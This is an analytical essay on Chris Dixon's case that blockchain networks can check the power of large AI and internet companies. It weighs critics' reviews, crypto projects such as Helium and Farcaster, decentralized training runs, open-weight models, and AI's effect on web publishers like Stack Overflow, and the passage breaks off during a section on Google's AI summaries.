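# Chris Dixon's argument that blockchains can counter AI centralization

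## Dixon's case for blockchain networks and how it has fared

Chris Dixon is an American venture capitalist who argues that blockchains can move power and money on the internet from a handful of large companies back to the people who use it and build on it. He first made this argument about social networks and app stores, and now extends it to AI because he expects AI to benefit companies that already have the most capital and data. His book *Read Write Own* (2024) makes the argument most fully. Several of the book's critics share his complaint about the large platforms but reject his remedy.

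Dixon began as a software developer. He co-founded SiteAdvisor, which warned people about dangerous websites, and sold it to McAfee. He also co-founded Hunch, a recommendation service that eBay bought in 2011. He joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2013 and has led its crypto funds since 2018. The first fund raised $350 million, and a later one raised $4.5 billion in 2022. A fifth fund of $2.2 billion, announced in May 2026, brought the total to $9.8 billion, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops ‘crypto’ from name of blockchain fund*. Dixon therefore has a large financial interest in the argument.

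A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers. They follow common rules to agree on each new entry, so no party can alter the record alone, and the network pays their owners in its own currency for this work. A token is a unit in that record that people can own and trade, and it may carry a right to payment or a vote. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them according to its code. For example, it could hold a pool of tokens and pay some of them to anyone who stores files for the network, without an employee approving the payment.

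### The attract-extract cycle

Dixon's essay *Why decentralization matters* (February 2018) describes a pattern that the book later named the attract-extract cycle. It starts from the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A new platform has few users and little to offer, so its owner tries to attract users as well as the developers, businesses and media companies whose products make the platform worth visiting. As more people join, the owner gains power over all of these groups. Once growth levels off, the easiest way to keep revenue rising is to take more from those already there, by collecting more data about users and competing with the outside companies for audiences and profits.

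His cases are Microsoft against Netscape, whose web browser ran on Windows; Google against the review site Yelp; Facebook against Zynga, which made games for Facebook's users; and Twitter against independent apps for reading Twitter. In the book, Dixon dates the Facebook and Twitter crackdowns to the early 2010s and argues that startups have since learned not to build on social networks. That leaves users with fewer new products and, as the political scientist Dave Karpf remarks in his review of the book, venture capitalists with fewer things to invest in.

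Dixon overstated the case when he called this life cycle predictable. He conceded in the same essay that Apple's and Google's mobile systems had behaved better than the others, though they still took 30% of payments and rejected apps for seemingly arbitrary reasons. YouTube still pays video creators more than half of its advertising revenue, many years after it became dominant.

Karpf also thinks Dixon's history leaves out antitrust enforcement, which he says shaped the computer industry for most of the twentieth century. For instance, a legal settlement with the US Department of Justice kept IBM largely out of software, which gave Microsoft its opening. Enforcement lapsed after the department in effect abandoned its case against Microsoft in 2001, and within a decade giant companies were buying up their potential competitors. If that's right, governments could do much of what Dixon wants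 without any blockchain, for example by requiring platforms to let rival services connect to them. Dixon allows that regulation may be part of the answer, but he worries that small companies, unlike large ones, can't afford to comply with it.

### Three kinds of network

The book sorts internet services into three kinds by who controls them. A protocol network, such as email or the web, runs on an open standard that no company owns. Anyone can build on it, and most of the money goes to the people and businesses that use it or build on it. A corporate network, such as Facebook or YouTube, belongs to one company. The company can raise capital, add features quickly and reinvest its profits, but it also keeps most of the money and can change the rules at any time. A blockchain network keeps its rules and funds in blockchain code, and its participants govern it. Dixon hopes it can be as open as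 email and still compete with YouTube.

Dixon's main case study is RSS, an open format that lets one program collect new posts from many websites. In March 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that RSS had been a real contender as late as 2008 (*Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*, Conversations with Tyler podcast, 2025). He thinks it lost largely because of hosting costs. A video blogger in 2007 could publish through RSS and pay to store and send the video, or upload it to YouTube for free. YouTube could afford this because its investors expected one winner to take the market. RSS had no company behind it to cover these costs. In Dixon's view, a blockchain network could cover them because a smart contract can act as a treasury, holding tokens and spending them on the same kind of subsidy.

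Cowen asked whether a company with some monopoly profit wouldn't spend more on innovation and innovate faster. Dixon granted that decentralized projects are harder to coordinate, but pointed to Linux, the free operating system, which was a mess in the 1990s and now runs most of the world's servers. Open-source programmers can reuse each other's work indefinitely, which he believes eventually lets them outdo a hierarchy. But Linux succeeded without a token, as did Wikipedia, the main success story in the 2018 essay. Both are good evidence for open collaboration, but we can learn very little from them about whether a network should pay its contributors in its own currency.

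Molly White, a longtime critic of the crypto industry, also disputes the premise about RSS. In *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, a review in her newsletter Citation Needed, she points out that podcasting runs largely on RSS and that Dixon's own website has a working feed. Dixon told Cowen that RSS survives "in a very niche way", and it plainly did fail as a rival to Twitter. But podcasting is a substantial industry built on an open format with no treasury, so such formats can succeed without a subsidy in some cases. The lack of a subsidy probably matters most where hosting is expensive, as it was for video.

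A treasury of tokens, unlike a company's bank account, can also pay for hosting only as long as somebody wants to buy the tokens. Dixon wrote in 2018 that participants in such a network share one goal, the growth of the network and a rising token price. In the book he separates a "computer" culture, which builds things over many years, from a "casino" culture, which speculates. Karpf denies that the two can be separated. His example is Axie Infinity, a blockchain game whose players spent thousands of dollars on the promise that they could earn a living from it, until its internal economy collapsed. The game was a real product, but the hope of rising prices drew in much of the money. This seems the most damaging point in Karpf's review, because it concerns the mechanism meant to fix what went wrong with RSS.

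### Take rates

Dixon measures how much platforms extract using their take rate, the share of money passing through a network that its operator keeps. The table applies rates he cites to $100 of revenue. The figures for Substack, a newsletter service, and OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, come from Karpf's account of the book.

| Service | What the $100 is | Take rate | Operator keeps | Other side receives |
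| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSea | sale of a collectible | 2.5% | $2.50 | $97.50 |
| Substack | newsletter subscriptions | 10% | $10 | $90 |
| Apple's App Store | payments in apps | up to 30% | up to $30 | at least $70 |
| YouTube | advertising | 45% | $45 | $55 |
| Facebook | advertising | about 100% | about $100 | about $0 |

The differences matter to anyone who lives off a small audience. Dixon likes an old idea of the writer Kevin Kelly, that a thousand devoted fans are enough to live on. He told Cowen that if each fan pays a musician $10 a month, that makes $120,000 a year. The musician would keep $66,000 of that at YouTube's rate and $117,000 at OpenSea's.

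Karpf accepts the idea of a take rate for the App Store but objects to the last row of the table. As he understands it, a take rate is the cut that a middleman takes from a deal between two other parties. No such deal takes place when somebody scrolls through Facebook, which provides a free service, sells advertising next to it and keeps the proceeds. Karpf doesn't expect a wage for reading Facebook, and he thinks that paying people for popular posts on X, formerly Twitter, mostly produced attention bait. His objection is stronger for ordinary users than for people whose posts bring in the audience that advertisers pay for, since those people do roughly what video makers do on YouTube, and YouTube pays them. Either way, the 100% figure treats the whole income of an advertising business as if it were a fee on a sale, so the last row doesn't measure the same thing as the first.

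Karpf also doubts that blockchains explain OpenSea's low rate. OpenSea is a company, and he thinks it charges 2.5% because traders would leave if it charged 15% or 30%. A defender of Dixon could answer that traders can leave because their collectibles sit on a blockchain that OpenSea doesn't control, whereas a YouTube channel can't take its subscribers elsewhere. That is a decent reply, but it implies that competition keeps the fee low and that the code doesn't guarantee it.

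### Whether the rules can stay fixed

Dixon's scheme depends on the operators of a network being unable to turn on its users later. The owner of an ordinary computer can change its software, but a blockchain's software runs across many machines with many owners, and Dixon concludes that such systems can "establish inviolable rules in software". He listed the safeguards in the 2018 essay. The code is open, so anyone can read the terms. Participants have a say through formal votes on the blockchain and informal discussion around it. They can also leave by selling their tokens or, in an extreme case, by forking the network, which means copying its code and running a separate version under different rules.

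White answers that blockchains regularly change their code, and that Dixon acknowledges this elsewhere in the book when he describes communities agreeing on software updates. The best-known case is Ethereum, the largest general-purpose blockchain. In 2016, after a thief drained a large investment fund that ran as a smart contract, most of Ethereum's participants adopted new software that undid the theft. A minority refused and kept the old record as a separate currency. White is right that the rules weren't inviolable, but the dissenters did get the exit that Dixon describes, and no single company could have forced the change through. The defensible version of Dixon's claim is that nobody can rewrite the rules alone, a protection that Facebook's users don't have.

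White's other objection is about who does the rewriting. Dixon seems to assume that a community's decision will reflect what its members want, but she thinks even a brief look at how such projects have governed themselves shows otherwise. Where votes come with tokens, the largest holders have the most votes, and they often include the founders and their investors. Members who lose a vote can leave, but the threat is weak because a fork copies the code without bringing the other users along. The network effect that keeps people on Facebook also keeps them on a blockchain network that has gone bad.

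### Helium and the undisclosed stakes

White complains that the book names no blockchain project that provides a non-speculative service at scale. The nearest thing is Helium, a company that paid people in tokens to run small wireless transmitters at home. Dixon presents it as the project that came closest to the old dream of a grassroots internet provider. White replies that Helium's original network carried small amounts of data for sensors and didn't provide ordinary internet access. It was earning about $1,150 a month in usage fees while investors valued the company at $1.2 billion. She adds that Helium had misled the public about its big-name clients.

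By then Helium was also trying to become a mobile phone network. It began advertising 5G service in August 2022, and White faults Dixon for repeating the claim, because she considers the service barely deployed and not really 5G. Her fee figure covers the sensor business, so it doesn't measure how the phone service has done since, but it does show how little people were paying to use the network when investors valued it at a billion dollars.

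The book doesn't mention that Andreessen Horowitz, Dixon's firm, had invested in Helium. White found no disclosures anywhere in it, despite many admiring references to companies that the firm has backed, and Karpf noticed the same about OpenSea and Substack. The introduction does describe Dixon's career as an investor, and the jacket states that he runs a crypto fund. But a reader who sees Helium presented as a success, or OpenSea as a model of low fees, would want to know that the author's firm owns part of it.

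The favourable reviews had the same reservation. Jeff John Roberts, who edits crypto coverage at Fortune, called the book "the most elegant and sophisticated argument for blockchain to date" in *In ‘Read Write Own,’ venture capitalist Chris Dixon makes a serious case* (2024). He admired its history of the internet and its discussion of the economics of take rates, and expected it to reach university reading lists. But he called Helium a colossal boondoggle and named two other failures that Dixon had backed and left out of the book, including BitClout, a social network that let people trade in the names of others without their permission. Roberts also asked why blockchains are taking so long to catch on if they are such an obvious solution.

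### Social networks and the retreat to finance

In 2025, Cowen told Dixon that he had tried Mastodon, a decentralized social network without a blockchain, and disliked it, and that nobody had urged him to try a new decentralized service in at least five years. Dixon replied that blockchains were succeeding mostly in finance. His chief example was stablecoins, tokens that track the dollar or another currency because the issuer holds matching assets. He cited a Visa tally of $3.5 trillion in transactions in one month. He said that for social networks, it might be that "some of the wars are fought, and they're over." He thought even a much better service might not succeed, given that three billion people were on Facebook's apps.

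He offered this as a remark about where to invest, but it also weakens his thesis. In 2018 he had named speed and capacity as blockchains' main limitations. In 2025 he told Cowen that blockchains had reached his old target of a one-second, one-cent transfer. The remaining obstacle was the incumbents' network effect, and overcoming it was one of the purposes he had given for tokens.

Farcaster is the clearest test so far. It was a social network much like Twitter, but users kept control of their identity and data. Dixon's fund was among its backers. In 2024 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. That June, Fortune (2024) counted just over 50,000 users on a single day, who wrote fewer than 30,000 posts. Seth Ginns, an investor at another firm, CoinFund, thought the bursts of interest in such networks were a sign that the idea had promise, and that Farcaster's co-founder, Dan Romero,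 was the right person to develop it. Eighteen months later, Romero shifted the company's focus to a wallet, an app for holding and spending tokens. According to The Block's *Farcaster shifts focus to wallet service over social app, citing growth potential* (2025), he wrote that he had tried to lead with the social network for four and a half years, but that it "didn't work for us".

In January 2026 the company sold Farcaster to Neynar, another crypto firm, and Romero said it would return all $180 million it had raised. Bloomberg's *Crypto Social Platform To Repay $180 Million to Venture Backers* (2026) confirms the plan. Romero insisted that the network was not shutting down and put its users at 250,000 a month, according to The Block's *Farcaster to repay $180 million to venture backers* (2026), but Roberts (2026), in *A crypto social media network’s failure raises an awkward question*,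 saw only bots and a small circle of venture capitalists. Romero's monthly count can't be compared directly with Fortune's daily one, and neither comes anywhere near Facebook's. The network did outlive its founders' involvement, as Dixon's design promises. In October 2026 Fernandez (2026), in *Qué pinta Farcaster en el proyecto de Balaji en Kazajistán*, described its place in a plan by Balaji Srinivasan, an early investor, to build communities in Kazakhstan. Attracting users was harder than keeping the network running. Farcaster had money, working technology and well-connected supporters, but most people stayed where their friends were.

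Roberts concluded that blockchains may suit finance and little else. He wrote that in about seventeen years the industry had produced three products that many people want: Bitcoin, stablecoins, and lending and trading through smart contracts. He quoted a post on X declaring Dixon's *Read Write Own* era over.

Dixon replied in February 2026 with *The long game for crypto*. He wrote that he had always expected finance to come early, and that many of his fund's investments were financial from the start. He argued that other uses need people who already have wallets and some trust in the system, so hundreds of millions of people may have to start with payments and savings before media or games can become popular. He compared this to the internet, which needed basic connections before it could have social media. He also blamed years of scams and hostile regulators for ruining the reputation of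 tokens, and hoped that new legislation would repair it.

This answers one of White's complaints, that Dixon never explained what blockchains were waiting for. The point about trust is also convincing, though some of the damage came from projects his own firm had funded. But Dixon gives no date by which his argument could turn out wrong. He compares crypto with neural networks, which took from 1943 until recently to succeed, and on that timescale almost no disappointment would count against it. His funds provide a shorter timescale for judging it, since they run for ten years or more and the first dates from 2018.

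On October 22, 2026, a16z Crypto became a16z Frontier and widened its scope to AI, robotics and other new technologies. Grigera Naón recalls that in May a spokesperson had told Fortune that the new $2.2 billion fund was "100% dedicated" to crypto entrepreneurs. Two other large crypto investors, Paradigm and Haun Ventures, had already broadened their focus in the same way. In his announcement, *a16z Frontier* (2026), Dixon called the change an expansion and promised to keep investing in crypto. He wrote that banks and payment companies now routinely build on blockchains, so it makes more sense to define a company by what it does than by its underlying technology. He also presented the wider fund as a return to his older habit of backing technologies long before they become mainstream, and he wanted to invest in the new products that AI makes possible.

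His explanation is fair for stablecoins, which have become routine infrastructure. It doesn't fit social networks or games, where no popular product uses a blockchain in the background. The announcement still describes a significant role for blockchains in the age of AI, mainly as a way for people and machines to pay each other and for new networks to get started, but it doesn't mention checking the power of large companies.

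## Can decentralized networks limit the power of AI companies?

Dixon was enthusiastic about AI well before he worried about who would control it. In *What's Next in Computing?* (2016), he wrote that AI might be entering a golden age, and he expected it to power new devices such as drones, self-driving cars and virtual reality headsets. He thought it would help small teams, because researchers were giving away their papers, data and software, and startups could compete through "data network effects", in which users supply data that improves the product, which then attracts more users. His example was Waze, whose maps he considered better than those of much richer rivals. He mentioned blockchains only in passing. That April, he called bitcoin a "long-term project" in StrictlyVC's *Chris Dixon on Competing with Internet Giants for AI and VR Talent* (2016).

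In March 2016, Dixon wrote on his blog about an "era of bundling" and named Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. By early 2024, he had connected the power of big companies to AI. In an interview about his book for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, he said he was "very pro AI" but called it "a very centralizing technology" because it rewards companies with a lot of capital and data. He proposed blockchains as the natural counterweight.

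He explained the worry more fully to Cowen in 2025. By his rough estimate, 90% of the new market value in the early internet went to startups, while 90% of the value that smartphones created went to companies that were already large. He fears that AI will follow the smartphone pattern, since the incumbents have the data, the money for training and billions of users to whom they can offer a new product. He added that this would be bad for venture capitalists but might be very good for society, because consumers would get much of the benefit. He also raised the concern that within five years people might get all their news and political information from an AI, whose maker could then shape what they know.

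So far AI fits neither pattern neatly. OpenAI and Anthropic, which made ChatGPT and Claude, were both startups, so new companies can enter the market. But both needed enormous amounts of capital, as Dixon would predict. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial exception. It came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

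### Open models and the government of Peru

Dixon told Cowen that the one issue he would pick to make the future of AI better is strong open-source AI, so that people have a choice and can audit what they use. In practice, open-source AI mostly means open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify.

Cowen asked whether Peru would still have a government if it handed its schools, treasury and defence to foreign AI systems, or whether the companies would in effect have taken over. Dixon answered that it matters whether Peruvians can download DeepSeek's weights and change them. Cowen replied that somebody still has to manage an open model, and that a fairly poor country would need a firm like McKinsey, perhaps the AI company itself, to fit the model into its systems. Dixon called these hard questions and conceded that not every country could do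 the work, but he still expected demand from governments and companies to make open models one of the two dominant kinds.

I think Dixon is right that once Peru has a copy of the model, the supplier can't raise the price, alter the answers or cut off access. But Peru would still depend on somebody else for the next version. It would also need chips and engineers, and it couldn't tell from the weights alone what data the model was trained on.

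Dixon knows about this weakness. In a conversation with his colleague David George, *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z's Chris Dixon* (2025), he called the supply of open models "a little fragile". Their makers often keep the data private, so outsiders can't reproduce the models, and the makers could change their policy at any time.

Researchers have since shown that a much more open approach is possible. In August 2026, a project called Marin began publicly training a model with 535 billion parameters. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, says the team documents the entire run online, including the data, the design and its predictions of how well the model will do. Marin has no token or blockchain. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and his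 wife Lori donated computing power to the project. Public money can also support large training runs. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union.

### Renting computers from strangers

Dixon's other remedy is to crowdsource computing. His example is Gensyn, which he compared to Airbnb. A startup submits a job too large for its own machines, and the network distributes it among people with spare chips. His fund led a $43 million investment in Gensyn in June 2023, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*.

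It is hard to verify that a stranger on the network did the work. Repeating the whole job would double the cost, but without a check, a supplier could get paid for returning plausible but false results. ChainCatcher, a crypto news site, describes four roles in Gensyn's design. A submitter posts the job, a worker does it, a verifier checks it, and a whistleblower looks for mistakes in the checking.

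Gensyn's later paper, *Verde*, describes a method for settling disputes. When two suppliers return different results, a referee finds the first training step at which they differ, then the first operation within that step, and re-runs only that operation. If each comparison halves the range, about twenty comparisons will find the step where they first differ among a million. Some blockchains already settle disputes over transactions in a similar way.

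This method has two difficulties. Honest suppliers with different chips often get slightly different answers, for instance because the chips round numbers in a different order, so Gensyn had to make the arithmetic produce identical results on different hardware. The method also needs at least one honest supplier on each job, because if all the suppliers collude on the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to investigate.

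Gensyn said in a December 2025 press release that its token is meant for paying suppliers, voting on the network's rules, and "staking", in which participants put down a deposit that they can lose for cheating. The release also reported that more than two million models had been trained on a test version of the network, but it did not say how large they were.

Gensyn's first product on its live network was Delphi, a market launched in April 2026 where people trade on the answers to questions and an AI decides who was right. The network takes 0.5% of the trading volume and uses it to buy its own token, then destroys part of what it buys, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform*. By August, Gensyn's documentation also described a way to run trained models and check the results, and a messaging system for AI agents. These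 products may be useful, but none of them lets a small firm train a rival to ChatGPT on borrowed chips.

### How far decentralized training has got

Other groups have trained sizeable models over the internet, and their main obstacle was bandwidth. During training, many chips each process a batch of data and calculate adjustments to the model's parameters. In a data centre, they pool these adjustments after every batch over very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that if chips did the same at typical home upload speeds, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years.

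Engineers get around this by having each site process many batches alone before it shares anything, and by compressing what it sends. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* likens its compression to JPEG, which keeps the parts of a picture that carry most of the information. These methods sacrifice some quality because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, using eight sites instead of one had the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre for the same result.

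The best evidence for Dixon's side is a training run that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*. Unlike earlier projects, which vetted their participants, it let anyone with suitable hardware join and coordinated them through a blockchain called Bittensor. Each participant trained a copy of the model for about 20 minutes at a time, then compressed the changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the machines spent about 94.5% of their time computing.

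Covenant also checks for cheating differently from Gensyn. A validator tested whether a participant's changes made the model better at predicting a small sample of text, then checked whether the changes helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. If they didn't, the participant got a negative score, because they might have copied somebody else's work. This measures whether a contribution was useful, which is much easier than proving that every calculation was right.

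The finished model has 72 billion parameters and performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. It scored 67.1% against Llama's 65.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% against Llama's 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It was trained on only about half as much text, so coming this close to Llama is an engineering success.

Participation was more limited than the word "permissionless" suggests. The organizers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They accepted at most 20 contributions a round, and at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. The updates travelled through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company.

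The table compares its computing power with that of other runs. The Covenant figure is based on the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. The Marin figure comes from Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), and the others come from Epoch AI or are calculated from its estimates.

| Model | Where the computing took place | Operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
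| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | vetted sites linked by internet | 6 × 10²² | one eighth |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | open to anyone with the hardware | about 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin (2026) | 11 donated Nvidia systems | about 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | company data centre | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 40 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | company data centre | about 6 × 10²⁶ | over 1,000 times |

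The companies can also repeat such runs quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month. At that rate, it would complete the computation used to train Covenant-72B in less than an hour. Labs also need computing for more than the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs took only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers.

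Decentralized training runs have been catching up with the frontier. Epoch AI found that they had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the trends will hold, because somebody has to supply the chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak to complete a training run of roughly GPT-4's size in 100 days. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, could train a model at the frontier of late 2025. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop decentralized training, but that decentralized runs are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

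Better methods for training AI across distant sites might not spread control over it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that one company could link many of its own data centres and draw electricity from several regions. The company would still own all the hardware.

### Whether AI needs blockchains at all

Even if Dixon is right that AI concentrates power, blockchains aren't necessarily the remedy, and some of his own remarks weaken the case for them. His case against Facebook rests on the network effect. But he told George that ChatGPT and Claude don't seem to have strong network effects and that their users can switch fairly easily. He also no longer believed in data network effects, which he had advised startups to rely on in 2016. He suggested to Cowen that the models might become a commodity, like a library of mathematical software that everybody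 uses. If so, AI companies can't easily follow the attract-extract cycle, and ordinary competition may keep them in check.

Dixon could answer that chatbots may become harder to leave as they store years of someone's files, passwords and conversations. He could add that the cost of training shuts out rivals even when users are free to leave. Both points are reasonable, but rules on moving personal data would address the first more directly than a token would, and the second is that rivals lack the money for training.

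Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, already provide some of this competition. Cowen pointed out to Dixon that Perplexity, an American AI search company, had built a version of DeepSeek into its product. In 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied a lot on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and called it fast and cheap.

Dixon's first remedy therefore seems to be working, at least in limiting prices and dependence on a few American suppliers, and it spread without a blockchain. Even if nobody can withdraw an open model, a government can still restrict its use, for example by barring it from public contracts.

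The strongest remaining role for blockchains is funding future open models. Chinese companies, Meta, the European public and Nvidia's chief executive have all paid for open models for their own reasons, and any of them could stop. Dixon wondered whether DeepSeek would keep releasing its work. A network that earned enough to train its own models wouldn't need a patron, and Covenant-72B shows that a blockchain can organize such a training run. For now, though, patrons look like the more promising source of funding, because Covenant-72B's funding depends on demand for tokens and Marin got about six times as much computing from a single gift.

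### Dixon's politics and his firm's

Dixon is optimistic about AI itself. In *Blockchain innovation will put an AI-powered internet back into users' hands*, a December 2024 op-ed for Wired UK, he wrote that "the doomers have it wrong". In his view, AI wouldn't end the world, but it would end the internet as people had known it. He gave no argument for the first claim. In his October 2026 announcement, he wrote that people were lucky to be living through such rapid progress and linked to his firm's essays on techno-optimism.

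Dixon is also suspicious of safety as a reason for secrecy. He told George that he was shocked by how closed AI research had become. The labs said they had stopped publishing for safety reasons, but he thought this was "also very good for their defensibility", meaning that it protected them from competitors. He is probably right about the benefit, but a company can profit from keeping its model private and still sincerely fear its misuse.

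Dixon is more moderate on regulation than his slogan about doomers suggests. He told McKinsey that regulation has a role, but that an expensive process for certifying frontier models would favour large companies. He pointed to the GDPR, the European privacy law, which he thinks helped Google and Facebook because they could employ thousands of people to comply with it. In the op-ed, he accused the internet giants of asking for regulation to keep smaller competitors out. Yet he told George that AI is too important to leave entirely to free markets, and he expects Congress to settle the main disputes.

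Dixon's worry about small firms is fair, but legislators can exempt them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training Covenant-72B took about one two-hundredth of that.

Dixon's firm takes a harder line. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups, or "Little Tech", and promised to support or oppose politicians on that issue alone, regardless of party. The firm is a major donor to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main political fund, and in 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Dixon shares the founders' concern for startups and also uses the phrase "Little Tech". In October 2026 he promised that his renamed fund would keep advocating "sensible crypto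 regulation", but he proposed no AI policy.

### The case for antitrust law

Karpf thinks Dixon can imagine no challenge to big tech except venture-backed startups. Karpf would rather use competition law, data protection law and a legal duty to let rival services connect. For AI, such rules might let users carry their history from one assistant to another, or stop a cloud company from favouring its own models over a competitor's.

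Dixon's complaint about compliance costs is weaker against antitrust, because antitrust cases target dominant companies. His better answer, which he gave to McKinsey, is that he hadn't seen significant momentum behind any regulation that would make the internet decentralized again. Karpf expects this reply and agrees that Congress is broken, but he argues that Americans need to repair their government anyway, and that this is at least as likely to succeed as Dixon's plan.

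That was a fair comparison in 2024, and it seems to favor Karpf more now that blockchain social networks have done so badly. Still, antitrust could stop a few companies from buying their rivals or shutting them out, but it can't make a frontier model cheap to train, so somebody would have to pay for the alternatives.

### Models that nobody can recall

Many people who worry about AI safety object to the lack of central control that Dixon likes most about decentralized systems. A company that discovers its model is dangerous can switch it off on its own servers, but it can't switch off the copies once thousands of people have the weights. If a network has no owner, a court may have nobody to order to shut it down. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, says the risks of distributed training include the spread of dangerous capabilities, models that are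 harder to shut down, and a loss of oversight.

Regulators currently have an advantage because frontier training needs huge data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that these are easy to track. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind training in data centres.

The best reply to the worry that no one can recall a model trained on a blockchain network is that these networks are far behind. Large companies have already released stronger open models, which can't be recalled either, so banning the networks would do little to solve the problem. Open models also let outside researchers look for flaws that a company might miss or hide. And it is also dangerous for a few companies to control the most powerful systems, which is the concern Dixon started from.

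But this reply works only while the networks stay weak. A network that trails by a factor of a thousand poses little danger, but it also does little to restrain OpenAI or Google. If it caught up, it could restrain them, but the safety objection would then apply in full. Open models could instead stay a generation behind, cheap enough to limit prices and too weak to do the worst damage. That middle position gets harder to hold each year because those models keep improving too. In his op-ed and interviews, Dixon doesn't say who should be able to stop an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

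## Paying creators when AI answers replace web links

Dixon also worries about what AI does to the people who make the web's content. They have relied on a bargain he calls the "economic covenant". A recipe site, for example, lets Google copy and index its pages and show a short excerpt in search results. In return, Google links to the site, which earns advertising or subscription money from searchers who follow the link. Nobody negotiated this arrangement. Dixon said on Conversations with Tyler that it evolved over about 25 years and worked reasonably well, though it favoured Google more than the sites.

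The sites do seem to have gained from it. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reviews research that found traffic to Spanish publishers fell when Google News became unavailable in Spain.

Google strained the covenant long before ChatGPT by answering some questions on its own results page, which Dixon calls "one-boxing". He told George that Google did this to Wikipedia, Yelp, lyrics sites and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers on whose board he used to sit. Chatbots, which learned from pages that people put online under the covenant, go further because they can write out a whole recipe, so the reader has no reason to visit the site. Dixon thinks this is probably better for the reader, but the site gets nothing for its work.

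Dixon fears that within five years people will get almost everything from a handful of services while the rest of the internet withers. He compares this to American television in the 1970s, which had four channels. He got much of his start through blogging, and he doubts that a new blogger could find readers once nobody needs links. When Cowen asked what a magazine like The Atlantic should do, Dixon had little to suggest, because he doesn't think a single publisher can fix the problem.

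### Stack Overflow as the canary

Dixon called Stack Overflow "the canary in the coal mine" when he spoke to Cowen in March 2025. He said the site's traffic was down by perhaps 80% because AI models had trained on its answers and programmers now asked the models instead.

His figure is about right for new questions. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports a 76.5% fall, from 108,563 questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 25,566 in December 2024. In July 2026 the site received only 1,442, down from a monthly peak of 207,204 in March 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

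But most people who use Stack Overflow only read it, and the evidence that readers have left is much weaker. In 2023 an engineer calculated that the site had lost about half its traffic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?* put the drop at 35% after allowing for a change in how Google Analytics counted visits. *1% of Stack Overflow Carries 59% of Its Google Traffic* (Halevi, 2026) estimates that American visits from search hardly changed, at 8.3 million in February 2022 and 8.6 million in January 2026. Those estimates rely on the site's position in Google's results and an assumed click rate, so they could easily miss people who read an AI answer and stop there. Dixon may have meant questions when he said traffic.

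The decline began before ChatGPT. Yearly questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and many programmers blamed unfriendly moderators. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% ran into obstacles such as being closed or getting no response. Yearly questions then fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025, and it's hard to explain most of that drop without AI.

Stack Overflow may also be a poor guide to other sites, since a programmer can test a chatbot's answer by running the code. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared Reddit communities whose questions a chatbot could answer with other communities, and ruled out a decline of more than 3.4% in the first months after the launch. Chatbots have since become better and more popular, but the result suggests that people don't always stop asking each other questions as soon as a chatbot can answer them.

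### How many visits disappear

Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many American search results in May 2024. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center, which first published the results that year. About 18% of the 68,879 different searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary, but in only 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

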